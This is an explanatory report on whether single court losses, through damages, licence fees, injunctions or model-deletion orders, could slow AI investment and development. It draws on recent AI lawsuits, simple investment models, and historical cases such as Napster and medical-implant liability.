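# Can one court loss slow AI? Forecasting the effect of single legal rulings on AI investment and development

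## What does it mean to say that one court loss slows AI?

AI companies face a growing number of lawsuits in the United States. Authors and publishers sue over books and articles copied to train AI models, and families sue over suicides they blame on chatbots. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) gathered 559 federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute, and found that the number had more than doubled since 2023. About 29% of the opinions they sorted by topic concerned intellectual property, 18% consumer protection and 8% harmful conduct. Another 27% concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, so the total overstates how often people sue AI companies.

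The United States has no federal framework for regulating AI, so judges apply older law to AI disputes one at a time. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) argues that courts already regulate AI this way, even if few people call it regulation. Supporters and critics of the industry often go further and say a single bad ruling could change its course.

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, made this claim in its strongest form in April 2025. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) wrote that "one case, one court, one bad ruling" could easily throw American AI off its present path for far more than a month. He was writing about tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongful harm to others. Injured people enforce it through private lawsuits, mostly in state courts and under state law, so the rules differ between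 states. Ball worried that one such suit would produce the first real safety standard for advanced AI. A judge and a randomly chosen jury with no special knowledge of the subject would write the standard, the peculiar facts of the case would decide what it covered, and nobody could know the result in advance. He added that the United States is competing with China, and that in AI development "every month matters".

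Ball's argument is about what could happen, and he names no earlier ruling that knocked an industry off course by itself. His nearest example is the insurance panic of the 1980s, when manufacturers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to buy cover. He blames that on the liability system as a whole, after courts had expanded liability for about two decades. He also points out that very few tort cases reach trial and almost none produce a precedent, so a decisive ruling is rarer than his sentence suggests. But only a few firms build the most advanced models, so a ruling against one of them would affect a large part of the field at once.

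The best-known reply comes from a different area, copyright law. Copyright owners can generally forbid others to copy their works, but US law permits some copying under a defence called fair use. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. *Market Design for AI* (2026) notes that fair use may therefore protect some AI training and leave other AI training unlawful.

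AI companies argue that training is fair use, and some have hinted that a contrary ruling would halt the technology. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that suggestion "ridiculous" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He reasoned that a company that loses on fair use can usually buy a licence, and has to stop only if it will not or cannot pay. Meta could pay, since its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, about 0.02% of the low end of the $460 billion to $1.4 trillion that the company expected generative AI to bring in over ten years.

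That ratio probably understates the cost of a loss. The $100 million was a sum under discussion, and damages for past copying would be added to it. Meta had also given up on licensing because individual authors, not publishers, mostly held the rights to license books for AI training. Chhabria expected a licensing market to form, but he acknowledged that much of his discussion rested on his general understanding of the technology. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, so his remark about adverse rulings did not affect the outcome.

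Others have reached the same view, though all expect a loss to do AI companies some harm. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, quoted the "ridiculous" passage with approval. The copyright site Plagiarism Today, in *Why Copyright Won't Kill AI*, predicted that in the worst case, a blanket ban on training with copyrighted works, ChatGPT and most other popular models would go offline. They would later return, trained on licensed and public-domain data, but would be more expensive and less useful than before. Lyons (2024), in *Generative AI's Napster Moment*, thought AI companies would likely have to pay copyright owners, tools would get worse before they got better, and start-ups would face a higher cost of entry.

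### How a lawsuit becomes a rule

A guide for journalists from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, describes the stages of a civil case. The plaintiff files a complaint. The defendant answers it or asks the judge to dismiss the case, often by arguing that the law recognises no such claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a phase called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Otherwise, the case goes to trial.

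News reports often fail to distinguish these stages. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) presents a ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies as a game-changer, but the ruling was on a motion to dismiss. At that stage nobody has proved anything, and the judge decides only whether the suit may continue.

Very few federal civil suits reach trial. Federal trial courts, called district courts, closed 355,243 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, and 1,462 of them ended during a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. That is 0.4%, or 0.7% excluding one Florida district that closed 148,428 cases. The median case that reached trial took 30.7 months from filing. The median was 36.9 months in Northern California, home to many AI companies, and 51.7 months in the Southern District of New York, home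 to many publishers.

U.S. Courts says judges encourage the two sides to settle to avoid the expense and delay of a trial. Defendants also benefit because a settlement replaces an unpredictable verdict with a known sum, often keeps the terms private, and leaves no ruling for the next plaintiff to cite. In return, both sides give up the right to appeal. A settlement can still be a defeat, so "legal loss" here means a ruling, verdict or court-approved settlement that makes a company pay, or stop or change something it wanted to keep doing. One example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which received final approval on July 20, 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

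The losing side can usually appeal. An appeals court looks for legal errors in the existing record, without hearing new witnesses, and may send the case back to the trial judge. Most appeals wait for a final judgment, but some, called interlocutory appeals, come in the middle of a case (Baker 2023, *A Primer on the Jurisdiction of the U.S. Courts of Appeals*). For federal appeals of all kinds in the year to September 2025, the median time to a decision was 9.9 months from the notice of appeal and 33.9 months from the original filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*. The only court left after that is the Supreme Court, which hears arguments in fewer than 100 cases a year.

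A final judgment about a particular AI model will often come after the company has replaced it. By the dates in Chhabria's opinion, Meta went from the first Llama model to the third in fourteen months, less than half the median wait for a federal trial.

How far a ruling reaches depends on the court. A federal trial judge's decision binds the parties but no other judge. Under *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), a Supreme Court case, it does not bind even the same judge in a different case. The Seventh Circuit's *David Shelby v. M. Gelios* (2010) contains the same rule. A decision by one of the twelve regional courts of appeals binds the trial courts in its region, or circuit, according to U.S. Courts. Patent appeals are an exception, since they go to one specialised court for the whole country. State courts form separate systems, and rulings by federal trial and appeals courts do not bind them, according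 to Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2025).

The limited reach of most rulings weakens the "one court" part of Ball's claim. Tort is mostly state law, so a Texas court can decide the opposite way from a California one. Copyright is federal law, so a Supreme Court decision on fair use would settle the matter nationwide, but a trial ruling like *Kadrey* settles it only for the parties. A trial ruling can affect the rest of an industry only by changing the expectations of people it does not bind, such as other plaintiffs, insurers and investors. Lawyers and journalists still treat some rulings as deciding the legal position of a whole industry. This report counts a ruling as a landmark if they treated it that way at the time, whatever its formal reach, because picking landmarks afterwards would favour the ones that turned out to matter.

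What the court orders matters as much as who wins. Lawyers call the order a remedy, and the two main kinds are damages and injunctions. Damages are money, usually to compensate the victim for a loss, and punitive damages add a sum to punish the wrongdoer. US copyright law also offers statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving actual loss. These range from $750 per infringed work to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 works, the total would be between $75 million and $15 billion, so the number of works in a training set can matter more than the harm to any one author.

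An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It is the quickest way for a single ruling to affect a company, because a judge can issue a preliminary injunction long before trial and leave it in force until the trial ends. Ball's and Chhabria's arguments both depend on which remedy follows a loss. Chhabria assumes that a company can pay and carry on. An injunction that a company could not pay to lift would come much closer to what Ball fears.

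### Four levels at which a loss can matter

Suppose a court orders a chatbot company to pay a large sum and change how its product talks to children. If the company shrinks or goes bankrupt, that is a firm effect, a change in the fortunes of the company that lost. If its competitors add age checks or withdraw similar chatbots, the ruling has had a product effect, a change in the design, price or availability of the disputed type of product, whoever sells it. If investors pull back from AI in general, the result may be an industry shift. If AI capabilities improve more slowly than they would have without the ruling, that is a pace effect.

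An effect at one level does not imply an effect at the next. A bankrupt company's customers may move to a rival, leaving the industry's total unchanged. Licence fees could raise spending without making models improve faster. A ruling could also delay a company by months without changing budgets, if its researchers had to rebuild a training dataset without the disputed books.

In this reference, a ruling counts as shifting an industry if industry-wide investment or output departs from its earlier trend by at least a tenth for at least a year, and nothing explains the change better than the ruling. There is no standard definition of how large the change must be, so these thresholds are a judgment. A tenth is large enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuation in most industries, and a year rules out a brief panic. The test misses short shocks and slow effects that build up over a decade.

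### Two yardsticks

Ball and Chhabria disagree less than their language suggests. Chhabria rejected the idea that AI development would come to a halt "or anything close", but allowed that companies might "move somewhat more slowly". Ball was talking about a delay of months. A three-month delay would confirm Ball's claim without contradicting Chhabria's.

A short delay is also hard to see in spending figures. If AI investment is doubling every year and a ruling sets everything back by one month, each month's spending is 5.6% below what it would have been. That is under the one-tenth threshold and easy to mistake for noise in yearly totals. A two-month setback produces a gap of about 11%, which would meet the threshold if it lasted a year. With growth of 40% a year, a one-month setback produces a gap of less than 3%, and it takes a delay of nearly four months to reach a tenth. So on Ball's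 premise that every month matters, a ruling could do real damage without ever counting as an industry shift.

Four kinds of data could show an effect, and each has a weakness. Capital spending, the money companies put into data centres and equipment, covers most of the cost of AI, but companies commit it months or years ahead, so spending in the quarter after a ruling mostly reflects earlier decisions. Funding rounds respond faster because investors can withdraw, but a few very large deals dominate the total, so one deal that slips from December to January can look like a collapse. Sales of AI chips track physical capacity, but when buyers are queuing, one customer's withdrawal shortens the queue without reducing sales. Capability indices, which combine AI models' scores on many tests into one number, are the only measure of the four that bears directly on the pace of AI development. However,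 they cover only models that outsiders can test, so if lawyers delay a release, the index will show slower progress even if research never paused.

All four also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the ruling, because interest rates, export controls or a rival's new model may move the same figures in the same month. A lawsuit can also be public for years before it ends, and investors who expect a company to lose may have pulled back already. The figures then barely move on the day of the ruling, and the "earlier trend" already includes part of the ruling's effect.

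The UK government ran into this problem when Parliament required it to assess the economic effects of four options for copyright and AI. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives no monetary estimate for any of them because the evidence was changing too fast. The government knew of no frontier model training in UK data centres, so it had no domestic activity to measure a change against. The companion report, quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), left it uncertain whether copyright reforms "would secure significant investment" in AI.

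The usual way around the difficulty is to compare companies that a ruling exposes with similar companies that it does not. After a US copyright loss, the second group could be developers that train on licensed data or work under another country's law. But money and researchers may move from the exposed companies to the others, and the gap between the two groups would then overstate the industry's loss.

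## How can a court ruling change what an industry builds and spends?

It is easier to judge whether a ruling caused a fall in spending if we know how it could have. A legal loss can affect an industry in several ways, and companies, courts and legislators can offset much of the effect along the way.

### Damages and licence fees

Damages and licence fees affect investment differently. Damages are for something the company has already done, so they do not make the next data centre less profitable. A company with cash or willing lenders should still build it, and only a company short of money has to cut back. A licence fee recurs with every year or every new model, which makes each future project more expensive.

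A simple model can estimate how much added costs reduce investment. Let s be the rise in costs as a share of planned spending, and let e be the elasticity, the percentage by which investment falls when costs rise by 1%. Investment then falls by s × e. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies plan to spend $100 billion on AI next year and a court loss adds $2 billion in licence fees. Then s is 2%, and with an elasticity of 1, investment falls by 2%.

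An elasticity of 1 fits a company with a fixed budget. It still spends $100 billion, but $2 billion goes to copyright owners and $98 billion to everything else, so its total spending doesn't show the loss. Competing companies may raise extra money to cover the fees, which would put e close to zero. Nervous investors may push e to 2 or more. The fees would have to reach $10 billion a year to cause an industry shift if e is 1, and $5 billion if e is 2.

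The same fee is a much heavier burden for a small company. A $50 million licence is 0.05% of a $100 billion budget but half of a $100 million budget. A ruling of this kind could close start-ups, which face the higher cost of entry that Lyons predicted, and still leave the industry's total spending almost unchanged.

### Injunctions and deletion orders

The formula does not hold when a court forbids something, because a company can pay to escape an injunction only if the winner agrees. This gives the winner great bargaining power, since the loser will pay up to the full cost of shutting down, even if the disputed part of the product is minor. Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, paid $612.5 million in March 2006 to settle a patent suit that threatened to shut down its service (Barnett 2020, *Long Shadow of the Blackberry Shutdown*).

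Later that year, the Supreme Court weakened such threats in *eBay v. MercExchange*. Until then, courts had almost automatically ordered patent infringers to stop, according to *Roadblock to Innovation* (Mezzanotti, 2019). Afterwards, a judge could let the infringer continue and pay damages. The published version of *Roadblock to Innovation* compares companies with more and less exposure to patent suits and finds that innovation generally rose after the ruling. Barnett thinks the decision harmed innovation by strengthening incumbents that run large technology platforms. But he illustrates this with a single dispute, between Google and the speaker maker Sonos, so Mezzanotti's comparison is better evidence of the average effect.

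A harsher remedy would be to order an AI company to delete a model. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which it accused of deceptively harvesting Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithm that came "in whole or in part" from that data. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model, even if that data contributed nothing of value. He warns that the remedy could turn small claims into lawsuits that threaten the whole company. When he wrote, no court had considered the remedy.

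Copyright law gives judges a clearer power to order destruction, according to the legal review site Jotwell. The New York Times has asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed, and *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) examines that request.

A deletion order need not stop a company for long. If the company can retrain without the disputed data, it loses the money and months that a training run takes. Wilf-Townsend cites cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. For a company that spends tens of billions a year, the delay would matter more than the money, so the order would mainly slow its development.

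Deleting data is a milder remedy than deleting models, because a company can do without its copies of the training data once training is over. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic's settlement requires the company to destroy its pirated books within 30 days of final judgment. In March 2025 a judge denied music publishers even a limited preliminary injunction against Anthropic, one that would not have required it to retrain any existing model. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* explains that the obstacles were legal rather than technical.

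### Waiting for the answer

Uncertainty can hold back investment before any court has ruled. The usual rule is to invest when the expected benefits exceed the costs. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule is wrong when an investor can postpone the spending but cannot undo it, because building today means giving up the chance to learn more first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $150 million if AI companies win a pending case, or $60 million if they lose. An investor who builds now also earns $12 million in the coming year, which an investor who waits never gets. Let p be the probability that AI companies lose the case, and ignore interest.

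If p is the probability of a loss in court, building now is worth 12 + 150(1 − p) + 60p − 100, or 62 − 90p, in millions of dollars. An investor who waits will build only after a win, for a profit of $50 million, so waiting is worth 50 − 50p. The two are equal when p is 30%.

| Probability that AI companies lose | Expected profit from building now | Expected profit from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
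| 10% | $53 million | $45 million |
| 30% | $35 million | $35 million |
| 50% | $17 million | $25 million |
| 70% | −$1 million | $15 million |

At 50%, building now is still profitable on average, but a sensible investor waits because 50% is above the 30% threshold. That threshold is the income lost by waiting ($12 million) divided by the loss that waiting avoids ($100 million − $60 million = $40 million).

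Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, works through a similar example with a 10% interest rate. A factory costs $800 and makes one item a year, which sells for $100 now and for either $150 or $50 from next year on. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of the lower price exceeds 12%. His threshold is lower partly because an investor who waits also delays paying the $800, which saves interest.

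The result depends heavily on how much a loss in court would reduce the data centre's value. If AI companies had to buy licences after losing and the data centre were still worth $130 million, the investor would build whichever way the court ruled, and would gain nothing by waiting, however likely a loss was. Fear of a ruling stalls a project only if the ruling could make it unprofitable. Data centres also have other uses, and if those kept this one's value at $90 million after a loss, the investor would never gain by waiting.

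Competition also weakens the case for waiting. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when delay is costly, for example when a competitor could take a market with room for only one firm. If a year's head start is worth $36 million instead of $12 million, the threshold for waiting rises from 30% to 90%. If Ball is right that every month matters, companies are less likely to hold back voluntarily.

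The wait for a legal answer can also last much longer than a year. As of November 5, 2026, US courts had still not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Waiting three years at $12 million a year would also cost $36 million, so the threshold would again be 90%.

### Rivals, suppliers and insurers

A ruling against one company can expose rivals that do the same thing. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, stressed that its decision against Ross, a legal research start-up, did not concern generative AI. Copyright lawyers still expected litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Plaintiffs also keep filing new cases. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026)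 counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

The effect on the industry's total investment depends heavily on how many companies the ruling exposes. Suppose the losing company accounts for a fifth of that investment and cuts its own by 20%. The total falls by 4%, or by 2% if rivals make up half the gap. If the ruling exposes every company and they all cut by 20%, the total falls by 20%, with no unexposed rivals to make up the difference.

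A company can also lose something it needs because a supplier fears being sued. Vitek, the leading maker of a faulty jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Implants were a small part of the big chemical companies' business, and a growing number of suppliers stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, found that a bankruptcy and a wave of lawsuits, rather than any single ruling, caused implant patents to fall by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. This figure excludes jaw and breast implants, the types at the centre of the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo think AI could suffer in the same way, because its harms are hard to predict and many of its innovators are small enough to go bankrupt.

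A supplier that earns most of its money from AI developers, such as a chipmaker, has a strong reason to keep selling to them. Insurers have less to lose by leaving. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Ordinary businesses buy these policies, so the exclusion could discourage customers from using AI as well as companies from making it. The trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reported that the insurer Berkley had gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of professional cover. It also included a prediction that some insurers would charge an extra premium instead, which would make cover more expensive but keep it available.

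Insurers hold back partly because they lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses with, according to EconoFact. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. One source thought the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of potential claims. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. A company cannot spend money on chips if it has set that money aside for claims, so losing insurance works like a rise in s.

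### The cost of being sued

A lawsuit takes money and attention even if the defendant eventually wins. In a second study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading companies. While a company was fighting a large group of injury suits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new product in the disputed category. Its rivals in that category also launched fewer products, but the drop was smaller. Other categories were unaffected, and launches recovered soon after the litigation ended.

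Those companies were large enough to survive for seven years. In Northern California, the median time from filing to trial is about three years, so a start-up with two years of cash has to raise money again before trial, while the outcome is still unknown. Ross was already defunct when the Third Circuit ruled against it. For a small company, the filing of a suit may therefore do more damage than the judgment.

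The effect of lawsuits is easy to overstate, because organisations also drop AI projects for other reasons. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) sorts the reasons for dropping projects into six categories. One is legal and regulatory concerns, including liability and intellectual property. The others include technical failure and a lack of money or skills.

### What absorbs the shock

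An appeal can postpone or remove the effect of a ruling. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. Perplexity had warned that an injunction would make it lose its lead in AI shopping. Chesney refused to suspend the order during the appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court to do so, according to Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

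That gave the Ninth Circuit enough time to put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On August 4 the court threw out the injunction. The order never took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Anyone who had cut AI investment on the day of Chesney's ruling would have reacted to a restriction that never applied.

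The Ninth Circuit's reasoning shows how a company can sometimes design around a law. The anti-hacking statute punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises AI developers to consider this distinction when they design products, but warns that the court did not decide whether other designs are legal and that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

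Developers can likewise change how they obtain data. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could buy books, scan them and train on them, but he did not excuse its downloading of pirated copies. In Bloomberg Law's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* (2025), the lawyer Sarah Fink expected companies to respond by changing how they acquire material.

Redesigning a product during a lawsuit can be risky. According to Galasso and Luo, lawyers advise caution because plaintiffs may use a change as evidence that the original product was defective. This may be one reason medical device launches recovered only after litigation ended. Galasso and Luo also found that devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

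A settlement removes the threat of a ban but leaves the legal question open. Fink notes that because Anthropic settled, no higher court could use the case to decide whether training is fair use. A settlement can therefore protect the rest of the industry from a bad precedent while prolonging the uncertainty.

Licensing works if owners will sell licences, as music companies eventually did to Spotify and other streaming services after Napster. If the losing company cannot get a licence, a rival that has one may take its customers.

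Companies can also move the disputed activity abroad or rely on firms already there. Foreign implant makers suffered less than American ones after 1990 because they had better access to foreign polymer suppliers. Moving work abroad does more to maintain the worldwide pace of AI than to protect the American industry, which was Ball's concern.

Legislation is the most complete remedy but can be very slow. In 1998, eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy, Congress rescued the implant industry with a law that shielded material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting took another four or five years to recover, according to Galasso and Luo.

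A president can act faster, but with less force. In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group backed by large technology companies, asked President Trump to have his administration oppose large copyright class actions and "heavily compounded" statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in the New York litigation against OpenAI arguing that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use.

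The Justice Department argued that a ruling against OpenAI would suppress innovation and weaken national security, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). It also called Chhabria's analysis of market harm in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed". In the filing, which The Intercept published, the department cites a White House policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. The brief is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

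### What an industry shift would take

A remedy that only requires payment is unlikely to cause an industry shift. In the cost model with an elasticity of 1, licence fees would have to equal a tenth of all planned spending to cause one. In the waiting model, companies have no reason to wait if a ruling leaves their projects profitable. So the remedy would probably have to forbid something. A large enough bill can act like a ban, however. For example, maximum statutory damages on a large training set would be more than most AI companies could pay.

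Even a ban does little if companies can replace what they have lost. If they can train on licensed or public-domain data, the ban affects them only through the difference in price and quality, and the cost model applies again. To shift the industry, the ruling would also have to expose many companies at once, since otherwise rivals would take over the loser's customers. A new law within a few months would also prevent a shift, because the fall would end before it had lasted the year that the test for an industry shift requires.

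The implant industry met all four conditions in the 1990s. Big suppliers would not sell at any price, American firms had few alternatives, every implant maker depended on similar materials, and Congress took eight years to act. The 36% fall was in patents, so it does not show how far investment or output fell.

In AI, the closest equivalent would be a deletion order against several leading developers at once that survived appeal. The developers could still retrain if they had enough good data from other sources, so the size of the effect would depend mainly on how much worse the new models were.

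## What changed after the Napster, Aereo and Google Books rulings?

Courts decided three American copyright disputes long enough ago that we can see what happened in the decade after each ruling. The music service Napster lost in 2001, and the television service Aereo lost in 2014. Google won a case over its library of scanned books in 2013 and won again on appeal in 2015. All three still come up in arguments about AI. Lyons, for example, compares generative AI with Napster and notes that OpenAI relies partly on Google's victory to defend how it trains its models.

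### Napster

Shawn Fanning, a student, and Sean Parker released Napster in June 1999. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) explains how it worked. Users installed free software and put songs, stored as MP3 files, in a folder on their own computers. The software sent the file names to Napster's servers, which combined the lists from everyone online into one searchable directory. When a user chose a song, the server sent the internet address of a computer that had it, and the user's computer copied the file directly from that one. With this peer-to-peer file sharing, the music never passed through Napster's own machines. Napster had more than 70 million users at one time, according to The Independent's *Roxio offers $5m for bankrupt Napster's assets*.

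Eighteen record labels sued Napster in December 1999. Since users did the copying, the labels had to show that the users were infringing copyright and that Napster was responsible. Napster replied that its users were making fair use, because some sampled songs before buying them and others downloaded music they already owned on CD. The judges rejected both arguments, because users who sampled a song kept a free and permanent copy, and users who listed songs from their own CDs made them available to millions of strangers.

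Napster's responsibility was a harder question, because the Supreme Court's Betamax ruling of 1984 had protected the makers of video recorders on the grounds that the machines had lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Napster's technology might have lawful uses and refused to hold the company liable merely for building it. The court instead focused on what Napster knew and failed to stop. The labels' trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), had told the company about more than 12,000 infringing files, and some were still available. In one document, Parker had mentioned the need to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music. Napster could also have removed infringing users, but it profited from keeping them because a larger choice of music attracted more people.

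All of this happened before any trial. Judge Marilyn Patel issued a preliminary injunction in July 2000, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold and then upheld most of it in February 2001. The appeals judges changed the injunction so that the labels had to tell Napster which files to block, and Napster had to search its directory for them.

Napster's first filter looked for file names, so it missed songs whose names users had spelled differently. After three months of monitoring, Patel found that too much music was still getting through. Napster had already switched off file transfers to install a filter that recognised recordings by their sound. Patel ordered the company to keep them off until the filter worked, and told it that "the standard is, to get it down to zero".

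Napster's file sharing ended in July 2001, according to Plagiarism Today's *One Way AI is Definitely Like Napster*. A preliminary injunction closed the service nineteen months after the record labels sued, well before a trial was likely. The Ninth Circuit upheld the shutdown the next year. In *A&M Records v. Napster*, Beezer (2002) wrote for the court that the zero-tolerance standard covered only songs the labels had properly identified.

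Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. E-Commerce Times' *Napster Files for Bankruptcy* put its assets at $7.9 million and its liabilities at more than $101 million. The German media group Bertelsmann offered about $9 million for its remaining assets, but the bankruptcy court blocked the sale over concerns about good faith. Roxio, which made CD-burning software, then bought the patents and the brand for just over $5 million in cash, AP reported. Roxio took on none of Napster's liabilities, including the pending lawsuits, according to Pinsent Masons' *Napster's takeover by Roxio approved*.

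The Napster name stayed in use after the original company closed. In May 2003 Roxio bought pressplay, a licensed subscription service, from Sony and Universal, two of the groups that had sued Napster. Stereophile's *Coming Soon* reported that Roxio planned to turn it into a new Napster, encouraged by the early success of Apple's iTunes Music Store. The relaunched service had revenue of $111 million in its 2007 financial year but made a loss. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, bought it for $121 million in 2008, and the brand has changed hands several times since. John Acunto (2026), who now runs Napster, calls it an AI company.

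Users had alternatives to Napster before Roxio relaunched it. A programmer had already worked out how Napster's servers communicated and released OpenNap, which let anyone run a similar server. Kazaa appeared in March 2001, a month after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Kazaa and a similar program, Grokster, had no central directory like Napster's, so the companies behind them could argue that they didn't know what users were sharing and couldn't stop it.

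The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Grokster in 2005. The company lost because it had encouraged people to infringe, regardless of how much control it had over them, and the evidence included its efforts to attract former Napster users. LimeWire, another file-sharing program, lost on similar grounds a few years later. Users who wanted free music still had BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that anyone can build software for. Pamela Samuelson (2025) notes in *Generative AI* that file-sharers still use it widely. After each loss, the company disappeared and users moved to a design that was harder for courts to shut down.

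**What happened to the industry.** Record labels won the Napster case, but US recorded-music revenue still fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2012, by the industry's own figures. The labels blamed file sharing, which had survived the ruling. Online shops also let people buy one song instead of a whole album, which would have reduced revenue even without illegal copying.

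How much file sharing reduced sales was in dispute during the Napster case. The labels relied on a survey of college students and a study by the head of the sales-tracking firm SoundScan that found shops in college markets had lost album sales. Napster's expert concluded that file sharing increased CD sales overall, but Patel gave his report little weight because he had hardly supervised the survey behind it and offered little objective data. Later surveys found that file-sharers buy more music than other people, including about 30% more digital music in one American study. This proves little about cause, since people who love music probably both buy and copy more of it.

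Licensed digital music grew in the meantime. The subscription service Rhapsody opened in December 2001, five months after Napster's closure, and Apple's store followed in April 2003. US digital music revenue rose from below $200 million in 2003 to above $4 billion in 2012, according to Steven Marks, the RIAA's general counsel. That is growth of about 40% a year. Streaming first supplied more than half of US music revenue in 2016, and total revenue passed its 1999 level in 2021, without adjustment for inflation.

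Lyons thinks streaming replaced illegal file sharing by paying copyright owners. Those owners have benefited because popular older songs earn a fairly predictable income from streaming. Slater and Sinnreich (2025) report in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’* that investors now buy billions of dollars in bonds backed by music catalogues.

### Did the ruling cost digital music a decade?

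Music moved online after Napster lost, but Rutgers University law professor Michael Carrier argued in a 2012 article, *Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story*, that it might have moved faster if Napster had won. He interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, venture capital firms and record labels. They included a former head of Napster and Hilary Rosen, who had led the RIAA, according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*.

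Carrier's interviewees said that venture capital for digital music dried up. One called the field a "wasteland", and Carrier calls the period a "lost decade". His interviews suggest two ways the ruling could have caused this.

The risk of ruinous lawsuits frightened off founders and investors. Statutory damages quickly become enormous when a service handles millions of songs. A Jotwell review of Carrier's article gives the example of Viacom, which accused YouTube of infringing 160,000 works, exposing its owner, Google, to as much as $24 billion in damages. Most start-ups, unlike Google, could not afford to fight such a case. The labels also sued Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had backed Napster. One interviewee called that suit a cautionary tale for "anyone with a checkbook in the capitalist system". Another said the labels had threatened to sue him personally, and that defending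 the case would cost him $15 million to $20 million.

The victory also made the labels tougher negotiators. When they sued one service with several million users, it offered to pay whatever they wanted, but they told it to shut down. A senior figure at one label admitted to demanding such large advances that start-ups went bankrupt. The labels pursued several services that had been designed to comply with the Napster ruling, including one whose founder described it as "Spotify five years ago".

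Carrier thinks a win for Napster would have been better for everyone. The labels would have had to adapt, probably by making a deal in which Napster paid them an advance and a monthly fee for each user. They could also have collected detailed data on what people listened to. He says interviewees from all three groups agreed.

Marks (2013), in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, finds it hard to believe that Napster would have paid for licences after a court said it did not need them, since it had fought to avoid them. That objection fits a final victory better than the one available in 2001. If the Ninth Circuit had lifted the injunction, Napster would still have faced a trial and possibly billions of dollars in damages, and the labels would have faced a popular rival that they could not quickly close, so both sides would have had reason to make a deal. Congress could also have stepped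 in, as it has in earlier disputes over new ways to distribute music and television. Nobody, including the people Carrier interviewed, can know which of these would have happened.

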